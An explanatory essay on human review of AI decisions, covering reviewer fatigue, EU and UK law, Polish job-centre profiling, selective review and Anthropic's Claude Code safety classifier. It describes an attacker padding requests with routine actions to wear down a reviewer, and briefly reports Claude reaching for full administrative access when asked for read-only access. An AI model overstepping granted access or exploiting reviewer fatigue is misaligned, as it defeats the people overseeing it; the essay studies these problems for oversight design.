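The British advances scheme provides a real savings figure for the rule. It saved less than £5 million from around 7,000 rejections, or at most about £700 each. If a review costs £10, at least one review in 70 must end in a justified rejection for the scheme to break even. This test is narrow because it ignores the harm to honest claimants from delays and wrong refusals, as well as any fraud that the prospect of review deters.

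### Attention as a limited budget

The rule assumes that reviews don't affect one another and that the catch rate is fixed. If reviewers tire, each additional request takes up their time and also makes them less likely to catch a problem in the next one.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) turns this into a simple model. A coding agent proposes actions, and an automated guard gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The model assigns a penalty of 1 for sending a harmless action to the reviewer, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that nobody should have allowed. When the reviewer never made mistakes, sending almost every action for review gave the lowest total penalty on a difficult set of test actions.

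Turan then models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests, after which reliability drops by two percentage points per request to a floor of 20%. A dangerous action can now get through because the guard doesn't send it for review or because the reviewer is too tired to notice it. More requests reduce the first risk but increase the second, so the safest policy is to send an intermediate number.

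When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. At a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% for review and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% under full review. Sending more requests can therefore make the outcome worse, although in this model the best policy still has a person review most actions.

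None of these results comes from observing people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. The actual data are an AI model's risk scores for 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard cases, which Turan alone had labelled as safe or dangerous. Turan also had a language model judge the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

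The decline that Anthropic saw over its testers' sessions broadly matches the one in Turan's model, but unlike Turan's reviewer, those testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The formula also has no term for rest, so its reviewer never recovers after a break. Applying a figure like 64% from the model to a real office would be a mistake.

The order of requests also matters more than the main result suggests. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, so an extra request does damage only if it uses up attention before a dangerous one arrives. A benefits office that holds a day's drafts can have its reviewers start with the riskiest. Under the same formula, reviewing the low-risk cases last would then do no harm, and reviewers might still catch a few problems. A coding agent's user can't reorder requests this way, because the agent can't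 continue until the user answers each one.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions, and it became as likely to succeed as under the stricter guard by about 250. Sending fewer actions for review means the attacker has to add more routine ones, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

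### Workloads in software teams

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they provide some of the best evidence on what happens when AI output grows faster than the staff available to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

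The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume had also grown, the company was producing about as many changes without human review as it had previously produced in total. Over the same period, the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

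The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fairly fixed amount of attention and clicking "approve" on the excess. However, reviewers may have read some of these pull requests carefully before approving them without comment, and the records can't show how often they did.

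He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. The AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. The measures are also coarse, and the researchers warn that they miss defects nobody has fixed yet, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's own target counted merged pull requests and measured neither code quality nor how closely anyone had read the changes.

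Reviewers elsewhere seem to have kept up their scrutiny, but with longer delays. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software firms. After firms adopted coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30%, and the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Human reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of changes for correction. The share of employees who review code grew by 14%, with no significant change in total employment, so firms apparently moved people from other work. The number of finished features did not rise measurably. If review is the reason, as the study suggests, most of the benefit of writing code faster was lost to waiting for review.

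AI reviewers had taken over little of this work. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some form of AI code review, but it was involved in only 10.8% of pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, possibly because the most overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it. Developers in the study said that larger, more numerous and more careless submissions tired them and led to shallow or skipped reviews. StrongDM, a company the paper mentions, has given up on human review and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

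At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than three quarters of the code, but people are still involved in most code changes. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on its flagship model, finds that AI has automated some parts of its research and development but that humans remain involved. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Staff delegated 7.5% of pull requests entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed a person's work. A person also checks every change before release, including those an agent made alone. Delegating more of the writing therefore does not reduce the number of checks, and if agents help the company produce twice as many changes, its staff will have twice as many to review.

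### The argument that review is cheap

The harm of one error, such as a family wrongly losing its income, is more fairly compared with the time it takes to prevent that error than with the ten minutes an official spends on one review. Most reviews prevent nothing, either because the decision was already right or because the reviewer misses the mistake. If 2% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, preventing one error takes 100 reviews, or about 17 hours of work. If reviewers catch 14% of the errors, it takes about 357 reviews, or 60 hours.

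Sixty hours of review may well be worth spending to protect a family's income. The case for review weakens as the AI improves, because the number of reviews needed to prevent one error rises in proportion. If one decision in a thousand is wrong and reviewers catch 14% of the errors, preventing a single error takes almost 1,200 hours, or eight months of one reviewer's time.

The argument is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000,000 in harm, and a review costs 10. A reviewer who stops only 14% of the harmful actions prevents an average of 14 in harm per review, which is more than the review costs. At a 5% catch rate, the reviewer prevents only 5. An organisation that relies on this argument therefore needs to measure the catch rate with planted errors about as rare as the real ones, or as close to that as it can manage.

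Even when review passes the break-even test, there may be a better use of the money. If the benefits office could cut its system's error rate from 2% to 1% for less than reviewers cost, it would prevent 100 errors a month, as many as a team that catches half of the system's errors, without making anyone wait. But the test counts only errors, and some people want a human to hear their case even if the decision stays the same. For an applicant who values a hearing at more than 10, review is worthwhile at any error rate, provided that the reviewer listens, which is difficult in ten minutes with a finished draft on the screen.

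The office pays for the review, but most of the harm of a wrong decision falls on the applicant. If only 100 of the 1,000 comes back to the office, through appeals and compensation, the same rule shows that review saves the office money only when the error rate is above 20%, although it is worth having for everyone taken together above 2%. Between those two rates, an office that considers only its own finances would save money by dropping worthwhile reviews, which is a good economic argument for requiring review by law.

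## How review rules become inflexible

A legal duty to review decisions stops an office from dropping worthwhile reviews to save money, but it can also stop the office from changing how it reviews when the caseload, staff or AI system changes. Legislators, ministries and companies' compliance departments all write rules that become inflexible in this way, and four problems recur.

Review rules become inflexible most simply when one procedure covers decisions with very different stakes. If a coding agent requires the same approval to read a file as to delete one, it can cause approval fatigue. Users may then switch off every prompt, including the few that could have prevented damage. Sending only the riskier decisions to a person would avoid this, if the organization can tell which ones they are.

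A rule may also let the reviewer accept or reject each result but not change the system that produced it. If a scoring formula is unfair to one group, the reviewer has to correct the same mistake for every member of that group. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, similarly complains that people in the loop cannot steer.

Other rules formally allow overrides but make them more work than approvals. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a written explanation that a supervisor may read, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve doubtful results.

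Finally, a process may require human action when there is too little time for a person to respond. Before its fatal crash in Arizona, for example, Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the safety driver to brake. The computer detected the need to brake hard little more than a second before impact, which was enough time for a machine to start braking but hardly enough for a person to notice, decide and move. Chiodo and colleagues class insufficient reaction time as a failure of the workflow, not of the person.

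### Profiling in Polish job centres

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, which job centres had to use from 2014 to 2019, had all of these problems except the need for speed. It was a scored questionnaire, much simpler than modern AI, so it is easier to see where the inflexibility came from.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the software added up the scores for 24 answers, each worth 0 to 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second "assistance profile", and one above 59 put them in the third, for people it rated as hardest to employ. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help. People in the third profile, roughly one in three unemployed people, lost access to nearly all training, subsidised work and other regular programmes. The researchers estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000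 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

The labour ministry had a defensible reason for introducing the system. It wanted every office to assess people in the same way. Previously, staff had chosen whom to help from broad legal groups, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics complained that these choices were opaque, varied from place to place and favoured people who would have found work anyway.

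As a result, everyone went through the same interview, although some people could lose almost all support because of the outcome and others would be little affected. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2019), the software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor had to obtain the other 16. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. In December of that year, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The researchers suspect that counsellors never asked some of the questions.

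Counsellors also had to fit what people told them into a fixed list of answers. The 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

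Counsellors could not add an answer to the list or change the points. For example, the formula gave every woman one extra point, so a man whose answers added up to 59 stayed in the second profile, while a woman with the same answers scored 60 and went into the third. A counsellor who thought this was wrong could move that woman to a different profile, but the next woman would still get the extra point.

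Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile. The software warned them that it was recording the change, which the ministry could inspect. The ministry's manual allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between an applicant's attitude and answers. This encouraged counsellors to doubt the applicant, when the formula could just as easily be at fault.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, which would be one or two for a counsellor with 234 clients. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the system, says staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned an override.

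The low rate probably doesn't mean the profiles were nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Counsellors also knew about the option, since 49.3% had used it at least once.

The override rate also understates counsellors' influence, because they decided how to phrase each question and which answer to tick. The software did not record their reasons, so an open override was riskier for them than a generous or harsh reading of an answer. The controls on overrides probably encouraged staff to use their judgment where nobody could check it. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

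Pressure to end the system came largely from outside the job centres. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, had to go to court to obtain the scoring rules. State auditors found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then abolished the system.

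### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the main rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. (A simple points formula written entirely by officials, like the Polish one, would probably not count as AI under the Act.)

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses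 it, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

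None of these four paragraphs requires a person to approve every decision, so an organisation can comply with people on the loop and use different procedures for different stakes. But the listed powers apply either to a single output or to the whole system. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake can reverse it each time or stop the system, and Article 14 does not specify who must correct the underlying rule. Other articles require organisations to tell the provider about certain risks and serious incidents. These reports may lead to a correction, but they do not give the reviewer a say in it.

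Paragraph 5 is much stricter and applies to remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The same requirement applies whether a venue wants to ask a visitor for a ticket or have the visitor detained. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

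These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
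| 2 December 2027 | Systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For human oversight, at least, nothing of substance changed, because the wording of Article 14 is the same.

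Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats intervention in these cases as a safeguard for the person's rights and interests.

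The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this tactic harder to use in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person at the end of the process is not enough to avoid Article 22. If courts apply the same reasoning within a single organisation, an office that follows its software in 99.4% of cases, as the Polish job centres did, may have trouble showing that its staff make the decisions.

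The AI Act gives organisations less reason to add a token reviewer. Legal 500 reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. An organisation must meet the oversight requirements even if someone already signs off its decisions.

### The British test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

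The Act also permits more fully automated decisions than the old rule did, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People subject to a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, give their views, have a human intervene and contest it. For many decisions, British law therefore lets an organisation offer review afterwards to those who ask, instead of checking every case beforehand.

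The benefits employee who decides on a flagged advance without seeing the model's score would probably pass the test, while an official who approves each draft after a ten-second glance probably would not. The Act sets no minimum review time or expected override rate, so organisations between these extremes cannot be sure whether they comply.

### How much of the inflexibility is in the law

Apart from the two-person check, EU and British law leave organisations a lot of room to adapt, but much of it may disappear when they have to prove that they comply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist is cheaper, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to use the same procedure for every decision. An organisation that varies its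 procedure has to defend each distinction, so a word like "appropriate" could lead a cautious compliance department to adopt stricter and more uniform rules than the law requires. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* describes a similar difficulty. It says the hard part is turning the legal concepts into a working process.

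Poland is firmer evidence that practice matters more than the wording of the law. The law set out three profiles and the help available to each, but the points, thresholds and list of answers were in software that the ministry kept secret. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that the software did not match the law on how staff could change a profile. A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, finds that oversight depended on policy, the organisation, staff professionalism and the technology, so rewriting the law alone would probably not have fixed oversight.

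Still, the law was part of the problem. It gave unemployed people no right to appeal against their profile, and the Constitutional Court objected that parliament had specified too little about the data. A more detailed law would have brought at least some of the formula into public debate before it affected anyone. A vague law can therefore lead to a very rigid system for the people affected, because someone else writes the details and nobody outside can challenge them.

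How organisations treat overrides is also mostly a matter of practice. The EDPS lists reviewers' authority to decide as one of the assumptions people make about oversight. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems around that person penalise them for doing it. Article 14 does not address such penalties, but another article requires organisations to give authority and support to the people in charge of oversight. An inspector could reasonably ask whether productivity targets or the fear of a reprimand undermine both.

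### The case for fixed rules

A flexible rule is easier to weaken under pressure. A manager with a backlog can always argue that careful review would be disproportionate this month, and can argue the same next month. A requirement that two people confirm every match leaves much less room for that argument. Review can also decline without anyone deciding that it should, as seems to have happened at the software company that set out to double its output.

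Fixed rules are also easier to audit. An inspector can count signatures in an afternoon, but needs to know a lot about a system to judge whether its oversight is proportionate to the risks. A fixed right to human intervention also gives the affected person someone to contact. A Polish job seeker in the third profile would have gained more from a guaranteed appeal than from a general promise of proportionate oversight.

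The defence is strongest when breaches are easy to see and the rule secures something people value for itself, such as a hearing. It also works fairly well for the two-person check, where a false match could lead to someone's detention. If each person catches 50% of false matches, two who work independently catch 75%. If each catches only 14%, two catch 26%. These gains depend on the two people checking separately, as the law requires. If the second person sees the first one's confirmation before deciding, they may simply confirm the match too.

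Fixed rules work badly when they guarantee a review but managers can still cut the time or attention it gets. Polish job centres interviewed everyone they were supposed to, but each interview typically took about five minutes. Counting completed interviews would not have revealed this problem. A right to speak to an official is similarly weak if the official cannot in practice change the decision.

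A fixed rule also requires the organisation to keep carrying out every review after the system improves, although each one then prevents fewer errors. Changing the rule may take legislation, and even postponing parts of the AI Act took a new EU regulation.

It may be better for rules to specify what review must achieve and leave more of the procedure open. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective. A law could require organisations to publish their catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, and give people the right to reach an official who can change the decision. Organisations could then choose which decisions to review in advance. A published catch rate would be as hard for a manager to dismiss as a missing signature, and reviewers could not improve it by clicking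 faster. It would cost more to check than a list of signatures, and an inspector would have to choose the planted errors because organisations could make their own easy to spot.

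## Reviewing only some decisions

A benefits office that checks every draft spends most of its reviewers' time on decisions that were already right. It could instead use selective review, keeping the reviewers but sending them fewer cases. The hard part is choosing which cases to send, because a mistake in an unreviewed decision reaches the applicant.

### Routing by uncertainty

The oldest method gives people the cases the machine is least sure about. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition machines, which can make fewer errors by leaving more cases undecided. If leaving a case undecided is *c* times as bad as an error, the machine should decide only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where *c* is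 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the machine then answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.2, and otherwise leaves the case to someone else.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for leaving a case undecided, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information doesn't settle it, such as a claim whose bank statements fit two different household arrangements. More training data won't help if the deciding fact isn't on the form. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. Developers usually catch novel cases with a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model handles it.

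Chow's rule treats asking a person as a fixed cost, but reviewers make mistakes too, and more of them on some kinds of case than on others. A later family of methods, called learning to defer, also estimates the reviewer's chance of error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a case should go to a person when

system's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + cost of asking,

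where the cost of asking is again a fraction of the cost of an error. If the right-hand side is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule.

Suppose an error on a claim at the benefits office does 1,000 worth of harm and a review costs 10. The applicant has just moved in with relatives, and the system has a 10% chance of getting the household wrong. A reviewer who can phone the applicant has a 4% chance. The average harm from errors is 100 if the system decides and 40 if the reviewer does. Adding 10 for the review brings the reviewer's total to 50, which is still lower, so the reviewer should decide the claim.

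Choosing cases for review by uncertainty alone would sometimes select the wrong ones. If the claim depended on complicated self-employment accounts, which the reviewer misreads 12% of the time, a review would bring the cost to 130. The system should then decide the claim itself, even though it is just as unsure as before.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer decides the claim afresh. A reviewer who only checks the system's draft and catches 14% of its errors leaves 8.6% of such claims wrong. The cost, including the review, is then 96, compared with 100 without review. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of correct drafts, the cost rises to 105, and the office would do better without the review.

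### When reviewers have limited hours

Each claim sent to a busy reviewer delays others, so the burden of asking for review rises with the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model the reviewers as a queue. In their model, the best policy sends a case for review only if the expected harm of the system's answer exceeds the combined burden of the review and the congestion it adds.

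Suppose the reviewer finishes one claim every half-hour, and each half-hour of waiting does 1 unit of harm. The household claim is the last to arrive that day. With 40 claims ahead of it, waiting adds 40 to the earlier figure of 50. The total of 90 is still less than 100, so the claim should go to the reviewer. With 60 claims ahead, the total is 110 and the system should decide. Whether a person or the system decides the same applicant's claim would therefore depend on how busy the day is. An official would have trouble defending that to the applicant, even though it may be efficient.

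An office with several reviewers also has to decide who gets which claim. If it always chose the person most likely to be right, its best reviewer could end up with every claim. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns cases across the whole team within each person's limit. In tests on fraud alerts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts how many cases a reviewer has handled in a session. It can decide a hard case itself when it expects the reviewer to be too tired to help. The system was more accurate than methods that assume a reviewer never tires.

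Both teams tested their methods on simulated reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues chose the fatigue curve for theirs. Real reviewers may behave less predictably, so an office should expect smaller gains until it has measured its own staff's performance.

Mozannar and Sontag favour training the decision model and the routing rule together, so that the model concentrates on cases where the reviewer is weak. Alves and colleagues object that such a model will be worst at the cases it normally hands over, which it will have to decide itself if the reviewers are away. An office that can't guarantee its staffing probably needs a model trained on all the cases, even if that gives up some accuracy on normal days.

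### Confident mistakes

Routing by uncertainty fails when the system is confident and wrong, because no reviewer sees the case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the machine's probability estimates contain errors, as real estimates do. Suppose the system gives 9,000 of 10,000 monthly claims a confidence of 99%, which implies about 90 errors among them. If their true error rate is 2%, there are about 180, and reviewers who see only the other 1,000 claims cannot discover the extra errors.

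Fumera and colleagues propose a separate confidence threshold for each possible answer. A benefits office could, for example, require more confidence for a refusal than for an approval. This helps if the office knows which answers the system is overconfident about, but it can only learn this by checking some of the decisions the system is confident about.

Selective review can also hide the problem from an office that uses completed reviews to estimate the system's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues point out that a few good early results can make a confidence level look more reliable than it is. The office then stops reviewing cases at that level and never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by treating every confidence level as unreliable at first and letting more cases through without review only as evidence accumulates.

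Reviewers see mostly hard cases. People seem to stay more alert when their checks often find something, but the work is more tiring, and reviewers may lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. The office can also misjudge their accuracy, because someone who is wrong on 4% of all claims might be wrong on 15% of the hard ones, and the routing rule depends on the second figure. Mixing in some ordinary claims would help reviewers remember what those look like, and the British benefits department's random sample may already do this.

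### Routing by stakes

An organisation can also choose which cases to review by how much harm a mistake would do, which it can often judge without relying on the system's confidence. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries the user has set.

Agent developers have built similar tiers. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service separates actions that a person only has to confirm from those where the person takes back control to change the details. Some developers also support graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it builds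 a good record. The record should cover the same kind of action, though, since a thousand correct file edits are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with payments.

Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a wrong action can do. An office can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so people who had to approve only those would see about one action in 125. But Claude classified the actions itself, with a limited view of the systems around each agent. An action that is technically reversible can also do lasting harm. If an office wrongly stops a family's benefit, it can restart the payments, but the family may have lost its home by then.

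Someone has to define the tiers, and people disagree about which actions are dangerous. The majority view of Turan's three simulated reviewers matched Turan's own labels on only 74% of the actions. Broad categories also leave out context, because the same command can be harmless on a test copy and disastrous on a live system.

Tiers reduce the number of requests, which should reduce approval fatigue. They don't make a reviewer good at judging the requests that remain, so an organisation that has a person review its riskiest actions still has to measure that person's catch rate.

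### Random checks

Checking a random sample is the simplest way to find mistakes that the system is confident about. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 2%, 150 checks find at least one error about 95% of the time. At ten minutes each, the checks take 25 hours, compared with 1,667 for a full review. The office would have time to spend an hour on each sampled case and have the reviewer decide it without seeing the system's answer.

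That care matters because the formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they don't, *p* has to be multiplied by the share of errors they catch, and the sample becomes much less informative. The table assumes that 2% of decisions are wrong.

| Catch rate | Chance that 150 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 50% | 78% | 299 |
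| 14% | 34% | 1,069 |

Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If a careful reviewer finds three errors in 150 cases, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. Rarer errors need larger samples. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the office would need to check about 3,000 decisions, without missing any errors in them, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

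A sample of the whole caseload can miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applicants are foster carers, and the system gets 30 of their claims wrong. The 150 random checks have only a 36% chance of including any of those 30. Ten checks drawn from the foster carers alone would have about a 97% chance. An office should therefore sample separately from groups it has reason to worry about, although it can only do this for groups it has thought of.

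Sampling does very little for the individual applicant. If 200 of the month's decisions are wrong, 150 random checks will include about three of them, and the other 197 applicants keep the wrong decision. The office may use the results to fix the system for future applicants, but a family refused this month needs to know about the decision and be able to challenge it. If the sample reveals a systematic mistake, the office can reopen every similar case, though this helps those applicants later than a review beforehand would have.

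### A software reviewer with a person behind it

Coding agents take so many steps that some developers have software do the first check and involve a person only when the agent gets stuck. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an early version of the classifier that later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. It works as follows:

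1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has written.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
3. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about it before deciding.
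4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If there is no user to ask, the process ends.

The classifier assesses what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic reports a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

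Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%, a figure the August experiment lacked. But the second pass let more dangerous actions through. The full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

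The person in this design sees only sessions with repeated blocks. They can correct a classifier that is too cautious, or deal with an agent that keeps trying to do something risky, but they never see a dangerous action that the classifier allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The user could have said whether they had agreed, but the action went ahead without their review.

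The classifier is a Claude model, so the agent and its reviewer may share some blind spots. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that it judges the action and not the agent's argument for it. This makes the check more independent, but the company's AI still determines when a person gets involved. Routing by uncertainty has the same weakness, since the system's confidence score determines whether anyone checks its work. An organisation can limit the problem with checks the system can't influence, such as always requiring approval for a fixed list of actions and reviewing a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

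Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The classifier makes most sense for users who would otherwise approve actions by habit or switch off the prompts.

### Watching and stepping in

A person can also let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, which puts them on the loop. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests that users of Claude Code move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

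Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newer users approve each step beforehand and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users monitor the work and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is only four percentage points, and some of it may replace refusals that users would previously have made at a permission prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

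In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is close to what oversight is meant to do. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users noticed, so it can't show whether users catch a larger share of mistakes by watching the agent than by approving its actions.

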